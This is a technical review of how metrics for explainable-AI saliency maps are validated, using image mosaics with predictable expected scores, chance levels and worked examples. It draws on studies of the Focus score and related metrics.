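# Validating evaluation metrics for explanations using test datasets with known expected scores

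## Why a metric for explanations needs a test of its own

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Most of the work concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret as reasons. An explanation method takes a trained model, an input and the model's output, and returns something a person can inspect, such as a copy of a photograph with the decisive regions coloured in. Many such methods exist, and two of them can give different explanations for the same photograph and model. To choose between them, researchers use metrics, which give a numerical score to an explanation or to an explanation method as a whole.

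A metric can also be wrong, because it depends on assumptions about what makes an explanation good and on programming choices that affect the score. One way to test a metric is to build a case whose score we can estimate in advance and check whether the metric gives roughly that score. Suppose an image contains a cat and a sports car, and the model reliably tells cats from cars. A good explanation of the output "cat" should then highlight almost only the cat, so a metric that measures how much of the explanation falls on the cat should give a score near its maximum.

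### From a model to a score

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write the process as a chain. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a prediction $\hat{y}$. An explanation method $\Phi$ takes the input, the model and the prediction, and returns an explanation $\hat{e} = \Phi(x, f, \hat{y})$, which for an image is a grid of numbers. A metric $\Psi$ comes last and returns a single number:

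$$\Psi(\Phi, x, f, \hat{y}) = \hat{q}$$

Everything earlier in the chain affects $\hat{q}$. A low score may come from a poor explanation method, an odd model or a poor metric, and the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

In one example, a small image-recognition network learns to name handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. Three explanation methods each mark the pixels that mattered, and two metrics score the explanations for faithfulness, meaning how well they match what the network computes. The method that takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel ranked first of the three under one metric and last under the other.

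For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region an importance value. In many methods, this value can be positive or negative. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) interpret a positive value as a contribution to the target class (the class whose score the method explains) and a negative value as a contribution to the other classes. If a stray pen mark makes a 3 look a little like an 8, and the target class is "3", the strokes of the 3 should get positive values and the stray mark negative ones. Some methods can't show this difference. Two of the four that Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* give only positive values.

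People judge explanation maps by how they look, and this misleads them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of the metrics in the field, lays out four cases, depending on whether the model and the explanation method are each sound or faulty. If both are sound, the map looks sensible and the viewer is right to trust it. This is the only case in which judging by looks leads to the right conclusion. If both are faulty, the map can look just as sensible, for example when the model recognised a cow by the grass around it and the explanation method wrongly highlighted the cow. In the two cases where only one is faulty, the map looks wrong, and the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is to blame.

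### Two metrics that remove pixels

A popular family of faithfulness metrics avoids human judgement with a simple idea: if a pixel mattered, taking it away should change the output.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes pixels cumulatively, in order of the importance that the saliency map gives them. After each removal the tester runs the model again and records how far the probability of the originally predicted class has dropped. As Tomsett and colleagues give it, the score after $L$ removals is

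$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals, $f$ the probability, and the angle brackets an average over all images in the dataset. To take invented numbers, say a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as the three top-ranked pixels go. The drops from the starting value are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so this image scores 1.4/4 = 0.35. A map that ranked three irrelevant background pixels on top would score close to zero. The tester can also run the procedure backwards, least important pixels first, and then a small area is the good result.

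Faithfulness correlation removes pixels one at a time and puts each back before touching the next. For pixel $i$ the tester notes the importance $R_i$ from the map and the drop $\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the image with only that pixel removed. The score for the image is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, and the score for the method is the average over images. A value of 1 means that the drops rise in a straight line with importance; a value of 0 means no linear relation. (David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who proposed it in 2018, called it simply "faithfulness", which invites confusion with the property it is supposed to measure.)

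Both metrics depend on an implicit choice of what to replace pixels with, because pixels can't be removed from an image. Tomsett and colleagues tried two replacements, the dataset's average colour and a random colour, on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When they removed the most important pixels first and filled in the average colour, gradient⊙input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to that pixel, scored highest on AOPC. With random colours, SHAP, a method based on game theory, scored highest. When they removed the least important pixels first, gradient⊙input ranked last with either replacement.

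The faithfulness correlation behaved differently again, averaging close to zero for every method Tomsett and colleagues tried. The explanations may all have been bad, or single pixels may matter so little to the output that even a good explanation would have scored near zero. The experiment could not show which was true, which is the problem with an unvalidated metric. Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present their findings only as an illustration that such metrics can be inconsistent.

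The problem has persisted beyond that network. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that every new metric come with a standard sheet listing its assumptions and known failures. It includes a completed sheet for the deletion area under the curve, a close relative of AOPC. Two entries on that sheet apply to most removal-based metrics. First, an explanation method can score well by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model's confidence drops sharply for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Second, a correct explanation scores badly when several parts of an image carry the same information, because the model can still use the parts that remain.

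A review of eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 found that few metrics had any sensitivity or stability analysis when first proposed, and that validation outside the original setting is rare. Meanwhile, the number of metrics keeps growing. Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics from 362 publications and had to merge similar ones into 41 groups to make the list manageable. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 metrics each.

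### The missing answer key

A tester can check a classifier by running it on labelled images and counting the mistakes. Checking an explanation the same way would require the true explanation, which nobody has for a neural network. Hedström and colleagues point out that this problem extends to metrics. A metric takes the unverifiable explanation as its input, so its score is unverifiable as well. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

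*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of explanations for aerial and satellite images, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that an explanation has to be understandable to people and that understanding is subjective, so there is no absolute standard from which to compute an error. That seems right about whether an explanation is helpful, but less so about whether it is faithful, because what the network computes is a fact, even though nobody can write it down as a saliency map.

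Correct explanations to test a metric against are hard to obtain, even with synthetic data. Tomsett and colleagues generated images according to fixed rules, but they obtained true saliency maps only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble what they saw with more complex ones. Hedström and colleagues also warn that even when a dataset's designer knows which features determine the label, the trained model may rely on others.

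Both groups conclude that without true explanations, researchers cannot establish a metric's validity and should study its reliability, which can be tested without such explanations. These terms come from psychological testing. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability is the consistency of its results. A valid metric has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough, since a metric that gave every explanation a score of 0.7 would be perfectly consistent and useless. To study reliability, Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a set of tests based on how scores respond to small and large disturbances.

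This is a strong argument against checking scores one by one, but it does not rule out all evidence of validity. Psychologists validate anxiety questionnaires even though they have never had a true value for anxiety to compare them with.

### Predicting the score instead

*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports what a panel of 43 experts recommended for questionnaires in which patients describe their own health. The panel agreed that these have no gold standard, except when researchers compare a shortened questionnaire with its long original. Researchers can instead predict how the scores should behave if the questionnaire works. For example, people off work with low back pain should show more pain-related disability than those who are still working with it. The prediction should be made in advance and give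 the direction and size of the expected result. The panel advised against judging the prediction by statistical significance, since even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough participants. A test on ten thousand images has the same weakness. Each confirmed prediction adds some evidence that the questionnaire is valid.

Known-groups validation tests a measure by comparing groups that researchers already know to differ. In *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, Boateng and colleagues (2018) describe how they tested a scale of household water insecurity in Kenya by comparing homes with and without *E. coli* in their drinking water. Homes with *E. coli* had higher average scores, as they expected from earlier research. A prediction of no difference can be just as useful. Researchers testing a Swedish *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, which scores how much nursing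 patients need, predicted higher scores for basic care on a combined medicine and stroke unit than on a cardiac ward, and equal scores on two stroke wards with similar patients.

An expected-score test does the same for a metric of explanations, with specially built inputs in place of patients. The tester fixes a model, an explanation method and a dataset, and works out what score the metric should return from how the dataset was built, before running the metric and comparing the result. The expected score always depends on an assumption about the model. DFKI, the German research centre behind the 2025 review, states in its online catalogue of metrics that the usual assumption is that a model that predicts correctly does so for the intended reason. In the cat and sports car example, this means that the model recognises the cat from the cat itself.

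What the tester predicts can take four forms, and they differ in how much they demand.

- **A value near the maximum.** Fresz and colleagues arrange images of tabby cats and sports cars in a mosaic, a two-by-two grid that serves as one input. Hardly anything about a sports car speaks for "tabby", so nearly all positive importance should fall on the cats.
- **A value at chance level**, the average score of an explanation that carries no information about the model's decision. If the two classes are breeds of dog that look almost alike, positive importance should spread over the whole grid, and about half of it will land on the right breed by accident.
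- **An order between cases.** The mosaic of cats and cars should score higher than the mosaic of similar dogs, whatever the two values are.
- **A direction of change.** Here the tester alters one case step by step, for instance by scrambling more and more of the model's learned numbers, and predicts that the score will fall. Mokkink and colleagues draw the same line in medicine, between the validity of a single score and the validity of a change in score.

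Predicting a score near the maximum is a weak test on its own, because a metric that gives every explanation a high score will pass it. Adding a case where the expected score is at chance level exposes such a metric. Predictions about which explanation will score higher, or whether a score will rise or fall, are easier to justify beforehand because they need no exact number. However, a metric can satisfy them and still have a badly distorted scale, with 0.51 for an excellent explanation and 0.50 for a worthless one. How close a score must be to the predicted value depends partly on how much the scores vary between images.

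### Testing the metric and testing the method

Very similar experiments can test explanation methods rather than metrics. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) studied methods that explain an output by pointing to a training example, such as explaining why a picture was classified as a cat by showing a similar training picture of a cat. Its identical class test requires that the training example a method ranks as most relevant belong to the class the model predicted. The best of the fourteen relevance measures tested, which compares the directions of two gradients, met this requirement 99.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37.2 per cent for influence functions, a well-known technique for estimating how much a training example affected an output.

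Those figures rate explanation methods. Hanawa and colleagues call the fourteen formulas "relevance metrics", but each formula is the part of an explanation method that picks the example, and none of them scores a finished explanation. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness. A model might really have relied on a picture of a dog when it answered "cat", and a method that reported this truthfully would fail. Hanawa and colleagues therefore classify the test under plausibility, which is whether an explanation convinces its reader.

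An experiment of this kind assumes that the metric is sound and uses it to judge explanation methods. An expected-score test checks the metric itself, so it needs an explanation whose quality is already known, or at least predictable. The same setup can serve both purposes. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the share of cases that pass the identical class test, and derives the score expected from a method that assigns relevance at random, which is $1/C$ for $C$ equally common classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that is 0.1. If a large run with random relevance values scored 0.3, the error would be in the metric's code or in the derivation, because the run involves no actual explanation method.

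## How image mosaics turn class labels into a score

The test with cats and sports cars needs a metric that can score a saliency map without a record of which pixels the model used. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) proposed one that needs only a class label for each photograph, which any image classification dataset already has.

### Building and scoring a mosaic

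The tester picks a target class, such as "cat", draws two photographs of it at random, adds two from other classes, and arranges the four in a two-by-two grid. The networks in the study were trained on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each photograph keeps that size and the mosaic measures 448 by 448. Shrinking the mosaic to 224 by 224 would make the cats appear at half the size they had in training.

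Each mosaic gets a new random arrangement, because the score depends somewhat on which squares the target class occupies. Arias-Duart and colleagues used only photographs from outside the training set. Fresz and colleagues used training photographs in some of their mosaics and report that unseen photographs made no relevant difference.

The tester then asks the explanation method why the mosaic belongs to the target class. The Focus score is the share of positive importance that falls on the two photographs of that class:

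$$F(m) = \frac{R_c(\mathrm{img}_1) + R_c(\mathrm{img}_2)}{R_c(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the mosaic, $c$ is the target class, $\mathrm{img}_1$ and $\mathrm{img}_2$ are the two photographs of that class, and $R_c$ is the sum of the positive importance values in a region. If the target class is cat, and the two cat photographs receive 50 and 30 units of positive importance while the other two photographs receive 15 and 5, the score is 80/100 = 0.8.

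### Why the photographs stay whole

An explanation map that highlights the sofa in an ordinary photograph and ignores the cat may be faithful if the model learned to recognise cats by sofas. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that a tester has to disturb the input in some way to be able to identify a wrong explanation.

AOPC removes pixels, but the damage to the image can itself affect the model's output. A mosaic avoids this by changing what surrounds a photograph and leaving its pixels intact. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* addresses the same problem by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the removed pixels with plausible content.

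Few training photographs have a cat in one corner, a sports car in another and a hard edge between them, so a mosaic is still an unusual image. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that only the pixels along the borders, and the few activations they affect, are unusual. This is plausible for the networks they tested, which were all convolutional, with early layers that respond to small patches of the image. It is less clear for vision transformers, in which distant parts of an image can affect each other from the first layer.

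### The assumption that replaces the correct pixels

Arias-Duart and colleagues call the pixels a model uses to tell the target class from the others visual evidence. If these pixels were known, a tester could draw pixels at random, with probability proportional to their positive importance, and count how often the draw landed on visual evidence. Since they aren't known, Arias-Duart and colleagues assume that evidence for a class is more common in images labelled with that class. The Focus score is the probability that a pixel drawn this way lies in a photograph of the target class.

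They describe the score as an underestimate of the ideal one, because some evidence for "cat" may sit in the other photographs. The score can also be too high, because it can't detect mistakes that stay inside a cat photograph. For example, importance on a meaningless patch of wall behind the cat counts as correct.

This tolerance is partly deliberate. An older kind of metric checks whether the importance falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) recall a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that pointed to the snow would be faithful but would score badly against an outline of the animal. It would score well in a mosaic if only the wolf photographs contained snow. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model is sound. Fresz and colleagues warn that if every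 image of a class shares a background that no other class has, an explanation can score highly while revealing an obvious bias.

The assumption also requires the model to recognise the target class in the mosaic, which models often fail to do. Fresz and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on mosaics from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The larger network, ResNet50, ranked the target class first in 63 per cent of the mosaics and among its top five in 87 per cent. The smaller one, VGG11, did so in 35 and 59 per cent. When a model fails to recognise the target class, a map that spreads importance over all four squares may be a faithful explanation of its output. Fresz and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the model's accuracy.

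Mariotti and colleagues applied the idea more strictly to text, using sentences in place of photographs. They built their mosaics only from sentences that the model classified correctly when shown alone. As a check, they also scored mosaics of misclassified sentences, and those scores were lower and more scattered. Another way to make the assumption hold is to change the model. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) did this by giving each square of the grid its own classifier.

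### Adding negative importance

The Focus score discards negative values, so a map that correctly marks a sports car as evidence against "cat" gets no credit for it. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, brought the negative values in. A confusion matrix normally counts a classifier's right and wrong answers. Theirs sorts importance by its sign and by the photograph it falls on:

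- True positive ($tp$): positive importance on photographs of the target class.
- False positive ($fp$): positive importance on the other photographs.
- False negative ($fn$): negative importance on photographs of the target class.
- True negative ($tn$): negative importance on the other photographs.

Fresz and colleagues used the same four quantities to define seven metrics. Each quantity has to be a sum of absolute values. The printed formulas keep the minus signs, but according to the text, the scores use absolute values.

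Suppose a map gives $tp = 6$, $fp = 2$, $fn = 1$ and $tn = 3$. With the minus signs left in, sensitivity would come to 6/5 = 1.2, which is impossible for a share. With magnitudes, the seven scores are:

| Metric | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (Focus score) | $tp/(tp+fp)$ | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | $tp/(tp+fn)$ | 0.857 |
| Specificity | $tn/(tn+fp)$ | 0.60 |
| False-negative rate | $fn/(tp+fn)$ | 0.143 |
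| False-positive rate | $fp/(tn+fp)$ | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | $(tp+tn)/(tp+tn+fp+fn)$ | 0.75 |
| F1 | $2tp/(2tp+fp+fn)$ | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of importance in the target-class photographs that is positive. Specificity is the share of importance in the other photographs that is negative. Accuracy is the share of all importance that has the correct sign for the photograph it falls on. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and ignores true negatives. The two error rates, for which lower is better, are one minus sensitivity and one minus specificity, so they add no information.

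Multiplying every value in a map by ten changes none of these scores, but moving the zero point does, because it changes the sign of some values. Methods that produce only positive values have no true or false negatives, so Fresz and colleagues scored them only on precision.

### The score of an uninformative explanation

Arias-Duart and colleagues give the chance level of the Focus score as 0.5, since the target class fills half of the mosaic. Fresz and colleagues say that 0.5 corresponds to random guessing for their metrics in general. This holds for all seven metrics only under a condition that they do not state. The calculation below is not from their paper and uses only the definitions in the table.

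Take an explanation that places importance without regard to class. Let the magnitudes in the map add up to 1, and let $p$ be the share that is positive. On average, half of the positive importance falls on the target class, and so does half of the negative:

$$tp = fp = \frac{p}{2}, \qquad fn = tn = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

Precision is then $\frac{p/2}{p} = 0.5$, whatever $p$ is. Accuracy is $\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5$, again whatever $p$ is. For sensitivity, the denominator $tp + fn$ is one half, so the score is simply $p$. By the same steps, specificity is $1-p$. F1 comes to

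$$\frac{2tp}{2tp+fp+fn} = \frac{p}{p + \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{p}{p+0.5}$$

| Metric | Chance level | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| False-negative rate | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| False-positive rate | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F1 | $p/(p+0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.643 |

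All seven chance levels equal 0.5 only if positive and negative importance balance exactly. For precision and accuracy, the chance level is exact even when the score is averaged over many mosaics, because swapping the two pairs of photographs turns a score of $s$ into $1-s$. For the other metrics, it is an approximation that is most accurate when importance is spread over many pixels and $p$ varies little between mosaics.

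At $p = 0.9$, a worthless explanation has a sensitivity of 0.9, which is higher than the 0.857 in the worked example. In that example, only 8 of the map's 12 units are positive, so $p$ is 0.667. The chance levels are then 0.667 for sensitivity, 0.333 for specificity and 0.571 for F1, and the map scores well above all three. A tester who compares methods on these metrics therefore has to know $p$ for each method.

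The results of Fresz and colleagues show this effect. B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own saliency maps, scored well on precision, but their specificity was close to 0 and their false-positive rate close to 1. Fresz and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of negative values in B-cos maps, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If 98 per cent of the importance in a map is positive and precision is 0.9, specificity cannot exceed 0.17, even if every negative value falls on the right photographs. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, produced a fairly even balance of positive and negative values, and most of its scores on ImageNet were near 0.5.

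Sign balance may also make some of the metrics look more reliable than they are. Fresz and colleagues checked how consistently each metric ranked four explanation methods from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, sensitivity reached 0.85 and precision 0.61. They count the higher figure as a benefit of the additional metrics. But if one method always produces mostly positive values and another produces an even mix of positive and negative values, sensitivity will rank the first above the second on almost every image, even if neither method distinguishes one class from another.

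Mariotti and colleagues simulated an uninformative explanation for their text mosaics, using random importance values centred on zero. The scores clustered around the expected 0.5. This simulation could not have exposed the problem, because values centred on zero are the case $p = 0.5$, and the metric was accuracy, whose chance level is 0.5 for any $p$.

The layout of the grid also matters. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a grid pointing game in which each class appears at most once and the score is the share of positive importance that falls in a single square. The chance level is then one divided by the number of squares, or 0.25 for a two-by-two grid and 0.11 for a three-by-three one. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance in this game, although it would be no better than chance on the Focus score. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*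 (2026), which explains classifiers for very large images such as whole tissue slides, still includes the grid pointing game among its scores.

### Why good explanations score below 1

A Focus score of 1 requires all positive importance to fall on the target class, which Arias-Duart and colleagues call unrealistic. To find out why scores fall below 1, they built mosaics from pairs of classes that scored poorly together. They generated the explanations with Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer.

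One pair was peacocks and common iguanas. In one mosaic, the explanation of "peacock" scored 0.82, and the importance fell on the peacocks. In another, it scored 0.49, and some of the importance fell on an iguana's head, mostly on a round scale on its jowl that resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feather. If the network does respond to such circles, marking the iguana was faithful to the network but lowered the explanation's score.

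An image can also lack evidence for its labelled class. In mosaics that paired the class "classroom" with "kindergarten", one explanation for "classroom" scored 0.85 and another 0.60. The lower score came from a mosaic in which a classroom photograph showed no tables, and the network had difficulty detecting any evidence of a classroom in that photograph.

The averages were also below 1. Arias-Duart and colleagues tried up to six explanation methods on twelve combinations of network and dataset. The highest mean was 0.97, for a network that classified only cats and dogs. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and so more chances for features to be shared, the best mean was 0.88. These results are from 2021, and the networks were already old then, but the same problem would affect newer networks whose classes share features.

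### A perfect score from one pixel

Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation method can exploit the metrics by assigning importance to only one pixel. If that pixel lies on one of the cats and has positive importance, $tp$ is above zero and the other three quantities are zero, so precision, sensitivity, accuracy and F1 all equal 1. Specificity is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a second pixel with negative importance on one of the cars would make specificity 1 as well.

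The method works because a pixel with zero importance doesn't enter any of the four sums. A false negative in a mosaic is negative importance on the target class, whereas in ordinary classification it is something the classifier missed. Sensitivity therefore doesn't measure how much of the evidence the explanation found, since evidence given zero importance doesn't lower it.

Choosing the pixel at random would give an average precision of only 0.5, since it would land on the wrong class half of the time. A perfect score requires picking out the photographs that show cats, so it is still evidence that the method can tell the classes apart, but not that the map would help anyone understand the model.

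Real methods can partly approach this extreme. LIME divides an image into regions and estimates how much each one matters, and Arias-Duart and colleagues kept only the five most important regions. On cats and dogs with the VGG16 network, LIME had the highest mean score of the six methods, 0.97. On photographs of museum artworks, its scores varied more between mosaics than those of any other method, with a standard deviation of up to 0.28. With so few regions, a single one in the wrong square can change the score considerably. Reporting how much of the image each map marks alongside the score would make such cases easy to recognise.

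## Two pairs of classes with opposite expected scores

Fresz and colleagues tested their mosaic metrics on two pairs of ImageNet classes, cats with sports cars and two similar breeds of dog.

### The design

The first set of mosaics, Cars/Cats, combines "tabby" with "sports car", and Fresz and colleagues expected nearly perfect scores for it. The second set, Mountain Dogs, combines "Bernese Mountain Dog" with "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog", two large breeds with black, white and rust-brown coats that look alike to laypeople. Fresz and colleagues expected the models to be unable to tell them apart either, which would make both the models' predictions and the metrics' scores nearly random.

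Each set contains 200 mosaics, 100 per target class, and every mosaic shows two photographs of each class, drawn at random from the ImageNet training images. The two networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and received no further training. Arias-Duart and colleagues had retrained their networks for every dataset except ImageNet, so a network for cats and dogs had only two possible outputs. Using networks without retraining them tests models that people actually use, but it limits the tester to ImageNet classes, and 998 irrelevant classes compete with the two in the mosaic.

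Fresz and colleagues ran eight explanation methods. Four give only positive importance: LIME, Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The other four also give negative importance: Integrated Gradients, SHAP, B-cos, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. B-cos works only with networks built for it, so its scores come from different models than those of the other seven methods.

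A third set represents ordinary use and contains 10,000 mosaics that Arias-Duart and colleagues had already published, ten for each ImageNet class. The two other photographs in each mosaic come from random classes. Fresz and colleagues gave no expected score for this set.

### What the metrics returned

As predicted, Precision (the Focus score) was clearly lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars, with the ImageNet mosaics in between. The predicted values are harder to check because Fresz and colleagues give no number for "next to perfect" and show the scores as box plots. The scores also varied a lot within each set, with some mosaics scoring almost perfectly and others near the opposite end of the scale.

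Integrated Gradients scored far below the prediction for the easy pair, with a precision only a little above 0.5. Arias-Duart and colleagues had found much the same on a VGG16 network that told cats from dogs with 98.9 per cent accuracy, where Integrated Gradients averaged 0.51 and Grad-CAM 0.94. Even with an easy pair and an accurate model, the score is high only if the explanation method works. Other methods scored highly on the same mosaics, so the fault probably lies with Integrated Gradients and not with the metric.

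Fresz and colleagues describe the maps from Integrated Gradients as mostly noise that seems stronger on the relevant photographs. This would explain why its precision was above 0.5 on the easy pair while its other scores stayed close to 0.5. Suppose a map puts 55 units of importance on the cats, which are the relevant class, and 45 on the cars. Half of each amount is positive, so the sign carries no information. Precision, the share of positive importance that falls on the cats, is then 27.5/50 = 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all importance with the correct sign, is (27.5 + 22.5)/100 = 0.5.

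For the two dog classes, the expected near-random specificity score was well below 0.5. Chance-level specificity falls as the share of negative importance falls, and explanation methods produced an especially large surplus of positive importance on this pair. This surplus makes sense if a Swiss mountain dog has few features that count as evidence against "Bernese".

B-cos tends to highlight the upper left corner of an image, whatever the image shows. Fresz and colleagues suspect that the network uses the corner in place of the constant terms that its design leaves out. Because the photographs go into random squares, this corner belongs to the target class in about half of the mosaics. The artefact therefore pulls average precision towards 0.5 on every pair.

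Coarse maps have a related problem, since importance can spill over the border into the next photograph. Arias-Duart and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why mosaics scored higher when the two target photographs were side by side. SHAP avoided the problem in this experiment because Fresz and colleagues applied it to squares of 56 by 56 pixels, whose edges line up with the borders of the photographs. The score that counts as "next to perfect" should therefore differ slightly between Grad-CAM and SHAP.

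The ImageNet mosaics gave less clear results. LIME had the highest mean precision with ResNet50 but ranked fifth with VGG11, where Grad-CAM ranked first. No method did well on every metric, and the best mean specificity with ResNet50 was below 0.6.

### Could the models tell the dogs apart?

Fresz and colleagues chose the two dog breeds because people confuse them. But ImageNet lists the breeds as separate classes, so both networks were trained to tell them apart. How similar the breeds look to people doesn't show whether the networks learned to distinguish them.

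The published accuracies are not enough to answer the question either. They measure how often each network ranked each of the two classes first, or among its top five, when shown a mosaic. The last column of the table below is calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Network | Mosaics | Ranked first (each class) | In the top five (each class) | Neither class ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
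| ResNet50 | Cats and cars | 0.27, 0.175 | 0.73, 0.765 | 0.555 |
| VGG11 | Cats and cars | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.535 | 0.40 |
| ResNet50, B-cos | Cats and cars | 0.435, 0.385 | 0.875, 0.845 | 0.18 |
| ResNet50 | Dogs | 0.42, 0.49 | 0.995, 0.995 | 0.09 |
| VGG11 | Dogs | 0.405, 0.42 | 0.995, 0.985 | 0.175 |
| ResNet50, B-cos | Dogs | 0.345, 0.41 | 1.0, 0.995 | 0.245 |

The networks were more accurate on the dogs than on the cats and cars. Fresz and colleagues suggest that this is because all four photographs contribute to the same classes, rather than because the networks recognised the dogs better. They take the accuracies as a sign that the networks had learned the relevant features, which fits poorly with their expectation that performance on the dogs would be almost random.

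The figures for the dogs are compatible with both views. Given a mosaic of two Bernese and two Swiss mountain dogs, a network that never confuses the breeds would have high outputs for both, so each breed would rank first about half of the time and both would always be in the top five. A network that recognises this type of dog but can't tell the breeds apart would produce the same results, because its two outputs would be equally high and small accidental differences would decide which ranked first. Every mosaic contains both classes, so naming either one counts as a success. To find out whether a network separates the breeds, a tester has to show it one dog at a time.

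The low figures for the cats and cars are also less alarming than they look. Each class can rank first in only about half of the mosaics on average, so the combined figure of 0.445 (0.27 plus 0.175) is out of a maximum of 1. In the other 55.5 per cent of mosaics, ResNet50 ranked an absent class first. That class may have been a close neighbour, since ImageNet has several for both cats and cars, such as "tiger cat" and "convertible". A network that outputs "tiger cat" has still detected the cat, so an explanation of its "tabby" output should fall on the cat photographs, as predicted. The prediction would have less support if the top class was unrelated, and the published figures don't distinguish these cases.

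### When a low score is the faithful result

A faithful explanation can score close to chance even if the network separates the two breeds perfectly, because most explanation methods explain the output for one class. An explanation of "Bernese" covers everything that raises the "Bernese" output, including features that would raise the "Greater Swiss" output just as much.

A small model makes this concrete. It comes from the definition of precision and not from any of the studies. Suppose each photograph of a Swiss mountain dog adds an amount $s$ to the "Bernese" output, through features that both breeds have. Each photograph of a Bernese adds the same $s$ and a further amount $d$, through features that only a Bernese has. A faithful explanation gives each photograph positive importance equal to what it adds, so with two photographs of each breed

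$$\text{precision} = \frac{2(s+d)}{2(s+d)+2s} = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{s+d}$$

where $r$ is the overlap, meaning the contribution of a photograph of the wrong class as a share of the contribution of a photograph of the right one. With no overlap, precision is 1, and with complete overlap it is 0.5.

Suppose $s$ is 8 and $d$ is 2, and the "Greater Swiss" output works the same way with the breeds swapped. For a single Bernese, the network outputs 10 for "Bernese" and 8 for "Greater Swiss", so it classifies every dog correctly. Yet $r$ is 0.8, and a perfectly faithful explanation has a precision of only 0.56. The low precision on Mountain Dogs could therefore have occurred without the networks ever confusing the breeds. In that case, the prediction was correct but the reason given for it was wrong.

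Explaining the difference between two outputs instead of a single output changes the expected score, even with the same network and mosaic. In the example, the shared 8 units cancel out in "Bernese" minus "Greater Swiss". This leaves each Bernese photograph with 2 units of positive importance and each Swiss one with 2 units of negative importance, so precision is 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces an explanation method mainly for language models, includes a similar image example. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, a vision transformer's outputs were 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat", and the explanation was for the difference. A prediction about a metric therefore has to specify whether the explanation is for a single output or for the difference between two.

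A deeper problem with single outputs is that adding the same amount to every class's output changes $s$ but not the softmax probabilities. Image classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. In the example, subtracting 8 units from what every photograph adds to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, but $s$ drops to 0 and precision rises from 0.56 to 1.

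Real networks that make identical predictions can also get very different explanation scores. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a network's last layer that give the same predictions for every input. They then explained the class "bighorn", a wild sheep, with LRP and scored the maps in the grid pointing game, where only one square is correct. One version scored 65.7 per cent and the other 11.9 per cent. Anyone predicting the score from the photographs and the network's predictions would have to give both versions the same value.

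### Overlap in a single feature

The peacocks and common iguanas from the previous section contrast usefully with the dogs, because nobody would choose them as lookalikes. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that this pair had one of the lowest mean Focus scores. For each of the lowest-scoring pairs, they had a person interpret the maps for the mosaics with the highest and lowest scores.

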